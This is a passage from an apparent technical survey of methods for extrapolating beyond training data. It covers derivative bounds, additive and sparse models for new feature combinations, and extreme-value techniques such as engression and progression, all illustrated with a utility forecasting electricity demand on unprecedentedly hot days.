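Some condition on the derivatives is necessary. Samples from the negative half-line can't be used to tell whether a density is proportional to e^(−x) or e^|x|, because the two functions are identical there, but for positive x, e^(−x) falls while e^|x| rises. The condition rules out e^|x| because it has a corner at zero. It also rules out the infinitely differentiable function described earlier that leaves the parabola only above 1, because its derivatives near 1 grow too fast.

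### Derivatives no more extreme than those on record

All these bounds depend on constants such as L, ρ or M, which the analyst must supply. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take them from the data instead. They choose an order q and assume that, in every direction, the rule's q-th derivative stays within its range on the training support.

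The method bounds the rule at a new input x using a Taylor expansion around a training input x₀. The first q terms use the rule's value and lower derivatives at x₀. The last term uses the largest q-th derivative found anywhere on the support for the upper bound, and the smallest for the lower bound. The method repeats this for every x₀ and keeps the tightest bounds. Functions that meet the assumption come arbitrarily close to both bounds, so the bounds cannot be tightened without assuming more. The midpoint between them has the smallest worst-case squared error.

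If demand follows x², the forecast's accuracy depends on q. With q = 1, the slopes on record run from −2 to 2, so the bounds at x = 1.5 are 0 and 2. Their midpoint is 1, the same as the plateau forecast, and the true value of 2.25 lies outside the bounds because the parabola gets steeper above x = 1. With q = 2, the second derivative is 2 throughout the record, so both bounds equal 2.25 and the forecast is exact. But if demand levels off, the forecast with q = 1 is correct and the one with q = 2 is too high by 1.25.

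The gap between the bounds also indicates how much a forecast depends on extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the gap by the standard deviation of the noise and advise caution when this ratio exceeds 1. In their simulations, half the test points lay outside the training support. Ranking points by distance to the nearest training input mostly just separated the points inside the support from those outside it. Ranking them by the ratio also identified about half of the outside points as safe to predict.

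Pfister and Bühlmann tested the bounds on two real datasets, predicting the foliage mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. They sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight parts and predicted each part from the other seven. In some parts, the 80% prediction intervals from standard methods contained too few outcomes. Intervals widened with the first-order bounds avoided this but were somewhat too wide. This test is easier than the utility's problem, because six of the eight parts have training data on both sides. Pfister and Bühlmann write that "mathematical guarantees for extrapolation must rely on uncheckable conditions".

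### What the record can refute

Recorded data can show that an assumed limit is too strict, but not that it is loose enough for days hotter than any on record. If average demand at two recorded temperatures differs by more than L times the difference between those temperatures, L is too small, and clear curvature in the data rules out a straight line.

Noise in the recorded data can hide features that matter outside the recorded range. Suppose true demand is x² + 0.002·T₁₀(x). Within the recorded range, the second term never exceeds 0.002, which is less than its standard error after ten years of data, but at 1.5 it adds about 15 to demand. An engineer would reject that forecast because it is several times what the connected equipment could draw, which the engineer knows from the equipment and not from the demand data.

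It is harder for an engineer to vouch for ρ and Q, because they describe demand at complex temperatures. Suppose the utility automatically cuts off some customers at around 40.5 °C, or 1.25 on the rescaled axis, and demand follows

x² − 1.25/(1 + exp(−80(x − 1.25))).

This function is analytic at every real temperature and stays moderate in size over the planning range. On the record it differs from x² by less than three billionths, yet at 1.5 it is 1 instead of 2.25. Demanet and Townsend's theorem still holds, because the function becomes infinite at complex points very close to 1.25, which limits ρ to about 2 and the reach to about 1.25. But the utility could not determine from measurements on the record that ρ is 2 and not 5.

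The utility can partly check these bounds by holding back its hottest recorded days. If demand follows x² and the utility uses only days below 0.6, Pfister and Bühlmann's first-order upper bound at 1 is 0.84. Actual demand there is 1, which would show that first-order bounds are too narrow for the utility's data. Second-order bounds would pass this check, but they would also pass it with the cut-off scheme in place and then fail on days hotter than any recorded.

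Even modest outside knowledge can help. If the utility is confident that demand never falls as hot days get hotter, and that L is 3, demand at 1.5 must lie between 1 and 2.5. This halves the worst-case error, from 1.5 to 0.75. The cut-off scheme would break that assumption too, but the utility can learn of the scheme from its own operating rules.

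## Generalising to new combinations of features with additive and sparse functions

A day can be unlike any on record without being the hottest. Its temperature and day of the week may each be common but never have occurred together, or a feature that doesn't affect demand may have changed. Either way, the training distribution P and the test distribution Q can be disjoint, yet some function classes still allow guarantees about the error on Q.

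### One missing combination

Suppose the utility sorts its days into mild and hot, and into weekdays and weekends, and the record happens to contain no hot weekends. Average demand is:

| | Weekday | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 GW | 36 GW |
| Hot | 60 GW | no data |

A function is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. If demand is additive, a weekend lowers it by 4 GW at any temperature, so hot weekends average 60 + 36 − 40 = 56 GW. The forecast combines three averages, so their variances add. If the n days on record are evenly split between the three cells and the noise has variance σ², each average has variance 3σ²/n and the forecast has variance 9σ²/n. The error therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, even though the density ratio is infinite.

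This fails if the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Offices that close at weekends also switch off their air conditioning. If that saves a further 6 GW on hot weekends, demand is 50 GW, and the record looks the same. By the two-rule argument, every forecast is off by at least 3 GW under one of the two rules. The three averages can't reveal the interaction, because an additive rule fits any three numbers. With three temperature bands, three types of day and one empty cell, the other eight cells would partly test for interactions, since an additive rule has only five free parameters. But an interaction confined to the empty cell would go unnoticed.

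### When additive models carry over

*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It defines τ as the largest ratio, over all pairs of functions in a class, of their mean squared difference under Q to their mean squared difference under P. If the class contains the true rule, the target error of any model in the class is at most τ times its source error. If the class contains every bounded function, τ is the largest density ratio, but for a smaller class it can be far lower.

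For additive functions of two features that each take finitely many values, they show that

τ ≤ 2M/λ₂.

M is the largest ratio of test frequency to training frequency for any single value of either feature. λ₂ is calculated from a graph with a dot for each temperature band and each type of day, where a line joins two dots if that combination occurs in training. Each line is weighted by how often the combination occurs, and λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalised Laplacian matrix. λ₂ is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces.

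In the example, hot days and weekends each make up a third of the record, and every test day is both hot and on a weekend, so M = 3. The graph is connected, with λ₂ = ½, so τ is at most 12, and its exact value is 9. If the record contained only mild weekends and hot weekdays, the graph would have two pieces, and no amount of data could separate the effect of heat from the effect of weekdays.

A few combinations can connect the graph, but predictions that rely on long chains of them have high variance. Suppose ten temperature bands and ten humidity bands occur together only along a staircase of 19 cells, from cool and dry to hot and humid. An additive model can fill in the other 81 cells, but its forecast for the coolest, most humid days alternately adds and subtracts all 19 cell averages, so its variance is 19 times that of a single average.

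*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes when the training data determine an additive function's output for a new combination of any number of features. It encodes each combination as a string of zeros and ones that marks the value of every feature. The data determine the output if the new combination's string is a weighted sum of training strings, with weights that add up to 1. For hot weekends, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

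Dong and Ma also cover continuous features. Suppose there are d of them, each with the same distribution in training and at test time, and every pair is jointly normal. If the rule is a sum of arbitrary curves, one per feature, then

τ ≤ d/λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix in training. For two features with correlation 0.9, λ_min is 0.1 and τ is at most 20. If the features are independent at test time, the average squared density ratio is infinite for any training correlation above one half, so the usual guarantees for reweighting do not apply. As in linear regression, the bound gets worse as the training correlation approaches 1, and it reaches 200 at 0.99.

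Another of their theorems allows arbitrary interactions within each of two groups of features, as long as each group's joint distribution stays the same and all the features are jointly normal. Their proof technique does not extend to three such groups. Small interactions across groups are tolerable, but the resulting bound is weak. If the best additive function has a mean squared error of η, averaged over training and test inputs, the target error is at most 4τ times the source error plus (8τ + 4)η. For τ = 9, the coefficient of η is 76.

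If a model class allows every interaction between features, low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low error on new combinations of features. Dong and Ma show that a two-layer neural network can output zero on every training input and arbitrarily large values on test inputs some distance away. In a simulation with an additive true rule, they compared a sum of two small networks with a single larger network that could express everything the sum could. On the training distribution, the sum had an error of 0.00100 and the single network had an error of 0.00105. When the correlations between features changed, the error of the sum rose to 0.00118 and that of the single network to 0.01235.

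Some interactions are predictable too. If weekends lower demand by 10% instead of 4 GW, hot weekends average 54 GW. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang study a broader class of functions, in which each feature determines a vector and the output is the inner product of the two vectors. They divide the table of combinations into four blocks and predict one from the other three. For a finite table, this works only if the block diagonally opposite the missing one has the same rank as the whole table. In the demand table that block is a single cell, which is enough if demand is a simple product, but not if it is a sum of two products, because hot weekends could then have any value.

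### Features that do not matter

Aaronson and colleagues' bound based on the weight ratio fails when test inputs never occur in training. They extend it to cases in which the new inputs differ only in irrelevant ways. In their example, a network learns to distinguish photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. The rule "cat" fits these photos perfectly, but so does "cat XOR pixel colour", which gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The second rule is therefore wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel, and the divergence bound is vacuous for any class that contains both rules.

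Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed it in 1946. In their version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on one's vocabulary. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green thereafter) would need a date to define "green".

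Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that the world is already divided into features. If an object is described by its type (emerald or sapphire) and the time, the "green" rule uses only the type, while the "grue" rule uses both. They restrict the learner to k-sparse rules, which depend on at most k of the n features. With k = 1, the learner can use the "green" rule but not the "grue" rule.

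Their theorem assumes that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the labels have no noise. Let d be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on any fixed set of k features. If the training sample has at least

C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

examples, for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all of them has a test error of at most ε. This holds for every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by f or h, of which there are at most 2k. The other features can change in any way at all.

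The bound holds because whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features they use, and those features have the same joint distribution in training and at test time. The disagreement rate is therefore the same in both, and the classical theorem for learning without a shift bounds it. The k log n term arises because the learner doesn't know which features matter, and it grows slowly with n. For k = 3, it is about 21 with a thousand features and 41 with a million. If the two distributions overlap on the relevant features but don't match, with a weight ratio of at least r, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/r.

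The theorem requires the training and test distributions to match on all the features that f or h uses. Suppose they match only on the features that f uses. If k is 2, the learner may pick "cat XOR pixel colour", and the theorem then gives no guarantee for photos with a yellow pixel. Matching only on the features that h uses can leave out a feature that f depends on. For example, the utility may have an emergency scheme for cutting off customers that it has never used. A model that ignores the scheme fits the record perfectly but fails on the first day the scheme operates. The utility can compare training and test inputs on the features its own model uses, but it can't be sure which other features the true rule uses.

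This condition is stricter in one respect than the one for additive functions, because it concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features. If temperature and the day of the week both matter, sparsity alone gives no guarantee for hot weekends.

### Combinations of features, and imperfect rules

A rule that depends on one quantity may look complicated if the recorded features mix that quantity with others. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also consider rules of the form g(Wx), which they call subspace juntas. The matrix W reduces the n features to k linear combinations. The guarantee is the same as before, except that P and Q must match on the subspace spanned by the combinations in the true rule and the learned one.

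There are infinitely many possible combinations, so the required sample can be much larger. It can be infinite even when g is a single fixed function. For example, if g alternates between 0 and 1 on successive intervals of length one, and points lie at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, then every labelling of the points comes from some direction of projection. This is because the binary digits of the cosine of the angle between the direction and the line can match any sequence of labels.

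Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by requiring g to combine a limited number of polynomial inequalities. The bound on the VC dimension then grows in proportion to n instead of log n. With a thousand recorded features and a rule defined by one quadratic inequality in three variables, their bounds are about 250 if the variables are three of the recorded features and about 31,000 if they can be any linear combinations of the features.

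They also cover the agnostic case, in which no rule in the class is perfect and the labels may even change between training and test. Write opt for the lowest training error of any rule in the class and λ, as in the divergence bound, for the lowest sum of training and test error. The rule with the fewest training mistakes then satisfies

target error ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

given a sample of order (d + k log n + log(1/δ))/(r²ε²). The match, or overlap, now has to hold on the features used by the learned rule and by the rule that achieves λ. If it is exact, r is 1 and the bound is opt + λ + ε, with no divergence term.

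Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with 2024 US census data. They trained a logistic regression on about 81,000 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and tested it on about 59,000 people in Texas. The data had 711 input columns, and a penalty on the coefficients controlled how many of them the model used. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners.

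| Columns used (average) | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest model lost almost ten points in Texas, which could hardly have been predicted from the California figures. But a modeller who chose the model that did best on held-out Californians would have used about 449 columns and been only 0.6 points worse in Texas than the best model there. As Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, they compared columns one at a time and don't know which ones the true rule uses, so the experiment shows an association and doesn't verify the theorem's condition. The relationship between pay and these characteristics may also differ between the two states.

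### When one feature shifts more than another

Both kinds of structure matter when the shift is uneven. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study additive rules f(x) + g(y) in which f comes from a simpler class than g. In the demand example, x might be whether the day is a weekend, and y the temperature. Let ν_xy be the largest density ratio for any combination of the two features, and ν_y the largest for y alone. The standard bound multiplies the whole source error E by ν_xy. Their bound is

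target error ≤ 2(ν_xy · E_f + ν_y · E),

where E_f is the error in f that remains after removing any part that g can offset. A simple f is easier to learn than g, so E_f shrinks faster than E.

For a weekend effect and a temperature curve with a limited slope, E_f is of order 1/n and E is of order n^(−2/3). Suppose some combinations are 50 times as common at test time as in training, but no temperature is more than twice as common. With 10,000 training days and the constants in these rates set to 1, the standard bound is 0.11 and the new bound is 0.019.

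The result requires the class for g to be flexible enough to absorb any error in f that is predictable from y. Simchowitz and colleagues can also replace the density ratios with weaker measures. For instance, if f is linear, the factor that replaces ν_xy may be finite even when x takes only a few values in training and a continuous range at test time. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem lets each feature's own distribution change, unlike Dong and Ma's theorem for continuous features.

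In experiments on synthetic data, image recognition and imitation learning, they found that deep networks coped better with shifts in simple features than in complex ones, which suggests that the same pattern holds without additivity. This is mixed news for the utility, because the shift it worries about most is in temperature, which is also the feature with the complicated effect.

### Rare features that combine

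Every feature of a test input may have occurred in training, but some only once. Suppose the training data include one televised cup final, which raised electricity demand by 3 GW, and one solar eclipse, on a different day, which raised it by 2 GW. A linear model that has learned both coefficients predicts an extra 5 GW for a day with both.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analyse this situation for a linear model with many more features than examples. Each example contains a few features, and most features are rare. The learner chooses the best-fitting coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. Without noise, it recovers them in two stages:

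1. Examples that contain only common features determine the coefficients of those features.
2. An example with a single rare feature then determines that feature's coefficient, which accounts for whatever the common features leave unexplained.

If rare features become scarce quickly enough, few examples contain two of them, and the learner recovers nearly every feature that occurs in the data, so it can predict combinations that never occurred. With noise, a feature seen once has an error of about σ², up to a logarithmic factor, and the errors of several such features add up. If the cup final and the eclipse had only occurred on the same day, the data would determine only their combined effect, and the learner would split it equally between them.

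Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on a task in which each input was three images and the answer was the sum of their values. Ten unusual characters each appeared once in training, and every test input contained two of them. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented this network from memorising the training data and raised its test loss to 2.9, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. Success on the new combinations thus depended on both the additive design and memorisation. The test used the same images of these characters as in training, so only the combinations were new.

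These results contrast with those of the census experiment, where the model with the most coefficients did worst. Memorising a rare feature helps if the feature affects the output, but Zhou and colleagues note that it can do harm if the example is mislabelled or the feature is only spuriously correlated with the output. One example is rarely enough to tell these cases apart.

### Where the features come from

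The guarantees for sparse rules depend on the choice of features. Suppose that, instead of an object's type, the data recorded a feature z that equals the type until 2030 and the opposite type afterwards. All past data would be unchanged, but "grue" would depend on z alone, while "green" would depend on z and the time, so a preference for sparse rules would favour "grue". Subspace juntas don't solve this problem, because they allow only linear changes of features and this change isn't linear.

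In the cat example, "cat" is not one of the recorded features either. It depends on thousands of pixels, so no rule that uses only a few pixels can express it. An earlier processing stage has to extract it, and that stage must also work on photos with a yellow pixel, which the theorem does not guarantee.

Knowledge of causes can help with choosing features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) considers linear causal models in which the shift adds something to certain features. As the shift grows, error stays the same for models built on some subsets of features and becomes large for the rest. If the analyst doesn't know the causal graph or which features shifted, the guarantees can be much weaker even when the shift is large.

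The learner also has to find a sparse rule. Aaronson and colleagues prove how much data is enough but leave explicit algorithms as an open problem. Trying every set of three features out of a thousand would require fitting about 166 million models. Ordinary neural network training doesn't limit how many features the network uses, so the theorem doesn't explain why such a network would learn "cat" and not "cat XOR pixel colour".

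None of these results provides a guarantee when a relevant feature leaves its range in an arbitrary way, as temperature does in the original demand example. M is then infinite for an additive rule, and the weight ratio on the relevant features is zero for a sparse one. Additivity still makes the problem smaller. If demand is a temperature curve plus separate terms for humidity, wind and the day of the week, and only temperature leaves its range, the utility has to extend one curve instead of a function of four variables. It still needs a limit on that curve's slope or form above 1, and it cannot confirm from its record that the terms still add up at 45 °C, as they must.

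## Statistical models of how a relationship behaves in the tail

The analyst has to choose a slope limit or a polynomial degree. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, instead bases the form of the tail on a limit theorem. For most common distributions, the tail beyond a high enough threshold has nearly the same form whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Statisticians fit that form to the most extreme data they have and use it to extrapolate to more extreme values.

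### Exceedances over a high threshold

Choose a threshold u and keep only the days hotter than u. As u rises, the distribution of the excess over u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the excess is larger than y with probability

(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape. A positive γ means a heavy tail that falls like a power. At γ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If γ is negative, no day can be hotter than u + σ/|γ|.

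Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, also give the formula in reverse. If a share p₀ of days exceed u, the temperature that a smaller share p exceed is

u + (σ/γ) · ((p₀/p)^γ − 1).

When p corresponds to one day in so many years, engineers call this temperature a return level. Suppose 2% of the days in the utility's ten-year record, or 73 days, are hotter than 32 °C, and σ is 1 °C. For the hundred-year level, p is 1/36,500, so p₀/p is 730. With γ = 0, the level is 32 + log 730, or 38.6 °C. Other values of γ give quite different answers:

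| Shape γ | Ten-year level | Hundred-year level | Days above 45 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 35.5 °C | 36.8 °C | never (the maximum is 42 °C) |
| 0 | 36.3 °C | 38.6 °C | one in about 61,000 years |
| 0.1 | 37.4 °C | 41.3 °C | one in about 570 years |

All three shapes are compatible with a record whose hottest day reached 36 °C. The standard error of γ would be about 0.12 if the 73 exceedances were independent, but hot days come in runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

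The tail of a distribution can also approach its limiting form slowly. If daily values are normally distributed, an exponential tail fitted to the top 2% of days puts the hundred-year level 4.47 standard deviations above the mean. The true level is 4.03, and a day reaches 4.47 only about once in 700 years.

These calculations help the utility estimate how often it will face hot days. Estimating demand on those days requires a further assumption about how the output behaves when the input is extreme.

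### Fitting only the largest inputs

Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin (2023), in *On Regression in Extreme Regions*, assume that far enough out, the output depends on the direction of the input but no longer on its size. For rainfall at ten gauges, the size is roughly how much rain fell overall, and the direction is how it was spread among the gauges. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the training examples by the size of the input and keep the k largest.
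2. Divide each of these inputs by its size, which leaves only its direction.
3. Fit the output to the direction by least squares, with any learner.

The fitted rule then applies to every new input at least as large as the smallest of the k, including inputs larger than any on record.

The theory assumes that the output lies between −M and M. Its main assumption is that, among inputs larger than a threshold t, the joint distribution of the output and the input divided by t converges to a limit as t rises. In that limit, the input's size follows a Pareto distribution and is independent of both its direction and the output. The theory also assumes that the true rule approaches a continuous function of direction, at least on average.

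Clémençon and colleagues measure the error among inputs larger than t and let t grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rule's excess over the lowest possible error in this limit is at most the sum of three terms:

- a sampling term of order √(V/k), where V is the VC dimension of the function class;
- a threshold bias, because the k largest inputs are not infinitely large;
- a class bias, if the class doesn't contain the best rule.

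Under mild extra conditions, the threshold bias vanishes as k/n shrinks, but the theorem gives no rate. The constants in the sampling term are also large. For outputs between −1 and 1, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the part of that term that doesn't depend on the function class is about 1.5, while always predicting zero gives a squared error of at most 1.

If temperature is the only input, all hot days have the same direction, so the method forecasts the same demand for all of them and therefore assumes that demand plateaus. Clémençon and colleagues allow for growth in one case, where the output is a missing component of a larger vector. They predict the ratio of that component to the vector's size, so the component's forecast rises in proportion to the size of the other components.

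In a simulation that met the assumptions, random forests were tested on the largest tenth of new inputs. The full training set had 10,000 examples, each with seven input variables. The mean squared error was 0.012 after training on all the examples, 0.007 after training on the 1,000 with the largest inputs, and 0.004 after training on only the directions of those 1,000 inputs.

The gains were smaller on real data. Clémençon and colleagues predicted the daily return of one industry portfolio from the returns of ten others, and tested on the days with the largest movements. For food companies, the random forest's error fell from 0.70 to 0.63, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across random splits of the data. For soda companies, least squares did slightly worse with directions (2.42) than with the full data (2.35). The experiment hardly tests extrapolation, because the splits were random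 and on average fewer than one test day per split had a larger movement than every training day.

Clémençon and colleagues also propose a way to check the assumption. They give a random forest both the size and direction of the inputs, restrict it to larger and larger inputs, and record how much it relies on size. That reliance should fade if the assumption holds. In the simulation, it fell from 38% to 1% on one measure. For soda companies, it rose again among about the largest twelfth of days. This is close to the largest tenth used for testing, so the rise may explain the poor result.

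### Noise that enters before the curve

The two-rule argument assumed that the noise behaves the same way under both rules. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) studies a case where it doesn't. The usual regression model, Y = g(X) + η, adds the noise η to the output of a curve g. The model in *Engression*, Y = g(X + η), adds the noise to the input instead.

Suppose the utility measures temperature at an airport, but demand depends on the temperature in the city, which can be up to 2 °C warmer or cooler. On some days when it is 36 °C at the airport, it is 38 °C in the city, so demand on those days shows what happens at 38 °C.

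The utility doesn't know which days those are, but it can work out g from the spread of demand at each reading. Let q be some quantile of the noise, such as its maximum. If g is increasing, the same quantile of demand at reading x is g(x + q). The utility knows g well inside the record from the median demand at each reading, so it can solve for q there. It can then use q at the edge of the record to find g slightly beyond it.

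A difference of 2 °C is 0.11 on the rescaled axis. If g is x², the highest demand at a reading of 0.5 is 0.37, which is g(0.61), so the largest noise value is 0.11. The highest demand at a reading of 1 (36 °C) is 1.23, so the utility can conclude that g(1.11) = 1.23. If demand levelled off above 36 °C, the highest demand at a reading of 1 would be 1. The utility can therefore distinguish the parabola from the plateau, which it could not do if the noise were added after g is applied.

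Shen and Meinshausen prove that when the noise lies between −η_max and η_max, the exact distribution of the training data determines g up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest training input. They assume that the noise is symmetric and independent of the input, and that g is curved and strictly monotone, although g only needs to be monotone within η_max of the edge. For the utility, g is determined up to 38 °C, well short of 45 °C. If the slope above the record lies between 0 and 3, the possible values of median demand at 1.5 span 1.17 instead of 1.5. With more noise, g is determined further beyond x_max, and with unbounded noise the whole curve is determined in theory. In a finite sample, the distance depends on the largest noise values that occur.

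The learner has to fit the whole distribution of the output, because the mean or median alone discards the spread. Shen and Meinshausen train a neural network that takes the input x and a random number and outputs a simulated demand. The loss is the average distance between simulated and real demands, minus half the average distance between two simulated demands at the same x. This loss is smallest when the simulated demands have the same distribution as the real ones.

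If the noise is added after the curve is applied, the spread at 36 °C contains no information about 38 °C, and the two-rule argument applies again. Shen and Meinshausen show that in this situation, when g is quadratic and the training data contain only two distinct inputs, their method converges to the straight line through the two average outputs. If the rule is x + x² and the inputs are 0.5 and 1, the line predicts 3.25 at 1.5, where the true value is 3.75. This error is moderate, whereas a parabola fitted to the two points by least squares could predict any value there.

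In simulations with normally distributed noise, the estimated median stayed close to the truth for about two standard deviations of the noise beyond the training range. Shen and Meinshausen also built 590 tests from real datasets, each predicting one variable from another. They trained on the lower or upper part of the input's range and tested on the rest. Engression's squared error, averaged over network settings, was more than double that of the best method in 2% of the tests, compared with 21% for networks trained on squared error, 28% for quantile regression forests and 11% for linear regression. The tests include both directions for nearly every pair of variables. The noise model can hold exactly in both directions only if the relationship is linear, so engression evidently still works when the model is violated to some degree. Linear regression often came second, which suggests that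 many of the relationships were close to linear outside the training range.

### Matching rare outputs to rare inputs

Buriticá and Engelke note that climate-impact studies often hold the prediction constant above the largest training input, or leave out such inputs altogether. Their own method, progression, allows noise after the curve. It replaces temperature and demand by measures of how rare they are. If a share p of days are hotter than x, and p is below one half, the transformed temperature is

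x\* = −log(2p),

so each extra unit makes a day about 2.7 times rarer. Demand y becomes y\* in the same way. (Technically, this gives both variables a Laplace distribution.) The assumption about the joint tail is that, as x\* grows, the median of y\* approaches

a·x\* + b·(x\*)^β,

with a between −1 and 1, and β at least 0 but below 1. In practice they set β to zero and fit a straight line to the transformed data, using weights from a random forest that favour the training days closest to the new input. To make a forecast, they transform the temperature with a generalised Pareto tail, apply the line, and convert the result back to demand with a second generalised Pareto tail.

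Demand is high on cold days too, so the utility would fit the warmer half of its record separately. Suppose that in this half, demand exceeds 60 GW as often as the temperature exceeds 32 °C, the average excess over 60 GW is 1.5 GW, and both tails are exponential. If a = 1 and b = 0, each temperature goes with an equally rare demand. The forecast then rises by 1.5 GW per degree, to 79.5 GW at 45 °C. Increasing γ for demand from 0 to 0.1, a change of less than one standard error, while keeping its scale at 1.5 GW raises the forecast at 45 °C by about 20 GW, to 100 GW.

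Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of the median forecast shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The guarantee covers inputs rarer than the threshold by any fixed factor. It extends to even rarer inputs if the tails approach their limiting form fast enough, and for some heavy-tailed distributions it covers every input above the threshold. The proof assumes that neither temperature nor demand has an upper limit, so it does not apply when demand levels off permanently. The method also requires γ to be at least zero, although a slightly negative γ often fits a normal tail better at realistic thresholds.

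Many ordinary models satisfy the joint-tail assumption. For a heavy-tailed input, it holds if the true curve eventually grows roughly like a power of x and the noise has no heavier a tail than the curve's values. Inputs with lighter tails need stricter conditions. If the input and the noise are both normal and the true curve is a straight line, a is the share of the output's variance that the input explains.

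In simulations with 1,000 training examples, Buriticá and Engelke compared progression with engression and two kinds of random forest on a square-root, a quadratic and a cubic curve. Outside the training range, ordinary forests predicted constants and local linear forests predicted straight lines. Engression and progression both followed the curves better, but engression's slope was too low on the cubic, and progression overestimated the quadratic. For several inputs, they applied progression to each term of an additive model. This version had the lowest error when the true rule was additive, but engression did best under some shifts when the inputs interacted.

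### Simulating joint extremes

A planner may need to know how several quantities behave together once one of them is extreme. Gupta and Deo (*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, 2026) simulate such events with the same split into size and direction. They train a standard generative network on the directions of the largest observations, draw sizes from a formula, and multiply the two. For heavy tails, the formula is a Pareto distribution. For lighter tails, such as those of the normal distribution, the density falls at a rate that depends on the direction.

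If the directions are learned perfectly, the relative error of the estimated tail probabilities shrinks to zero for heavy tails. For light tails, only the relative error of their logarithms shrinks to zero, which is a much weaker guarantee. If the true probability is one in a million and its logarithm is off by 10%, the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about four.

Gupta and Deo tested the heavy-tailed version on 1,000 simulated observations of ten variables, using the largest 100 to represent the tail. They estimated the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given probability, and the average loss beyond that level.

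| Probability of exceeding the level | Error in the level | Error in the average loss beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

These are errors of the median estimate over 1,000 repetitions. In the last row, the true average loss was 18.7, and 95% of the estimates lay between 12.8 and 37.3. That range excludes variation from retraining the network, because Gupta and Deo trained it only once.

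They also simulated the losses of a second portfolio on occasions when the first exceeded its 1% level. The largest gap between the simulated and true cumulative distributions was 0.058, compared with 0.151 for a fitted multivariate t distribution and 0.270 for resampling the data.

Gupta and Deo say that their method may fail when the mechanism behind the tail changes with its level, when different components of a mixture dominate at different extremes, or when the rate of decay in a given direction oscillates. Their test data contain a mild case of the second problem because they mix tails with exponents of 2.5 and 3. The ratio of the heavier component to the lighter one grows with the square root of event size.

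They advise checking that the estimates stay stable across high thresholds. In preliminary tests with 20 variables, the error in the 5% level was 1.15% when the largest fifth of the data represented the tail and 11.78% when the largest tenth did. Using the largest tenth is closer to the limit the theory describes, but it left too few examples to train on.

### What data near the edge can refute

Each method requires something to remain true where there are no data, and observations near the edge can test only part of it.

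| Method | What must hold beyond the data | What would count against it near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Pareto tail | γ stays the same | Estimates of γ drift as the threshold rises |
| Regression on the largest inputs | Only direction affects the output | Size still helps to predict the output |
| Engression | The noise still enters before the curve and is independent of the input | The curve bends but the spread of outputs stays constant |
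| Progression | Rare outputs match rare inputs along the same line | The transformed data bend near the edge |
| Gupta and Deo's simulator | Sizes and directions follow the same pattern | Estimates change between high thresholds |

Most of these checks repeat the fit at a higher threshold, where few data are left. If the days above 32 °C have an exponential tail with σ = 1 °C, only about ten of the 73 exceed 34 °C. The standard error of γ is then about 0.3, so the utility could hardly tell apart the shapes in the return-level table. A lower threshold would give a more precise estimate, but for less extreme days.

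Even a perfect check would miss a change that begins outside the record, such as the earlier scheme that cuts off customers at 40.5 °C. Engression has a small advantage because outputs near the edge of the record depend on the curve slightly beyond it. For example, with temperature differences of up to 2 °C between the airport and the city, a cut-off at 37 °C would show up in the record, but one at 40.5 °C would not.

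Pfister and Bühlmann class engression among methods that assume a mechanism, whereas their own bounds limit the rule's derivatives. The utility can investigate a mechanism without waiting for hotter days. It could put thermometers around the city and compare their readings with the airport's. This would show whether the readings differ by as much as 2 °C and whether the differences are independent of the temperature up to 36 °C, but not whether they stay independent on hotter days.

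## Algorithms that certify their error or decline to predict

The methods so far produce a forecast for every test day, and their accuracy on the hottest days depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the record. An algorithm can instead abstain on some inputs and guarantee only that it will rarely be wrong on the others. The more often it abstains, the less useful it is.

### Rejecting individual inputs

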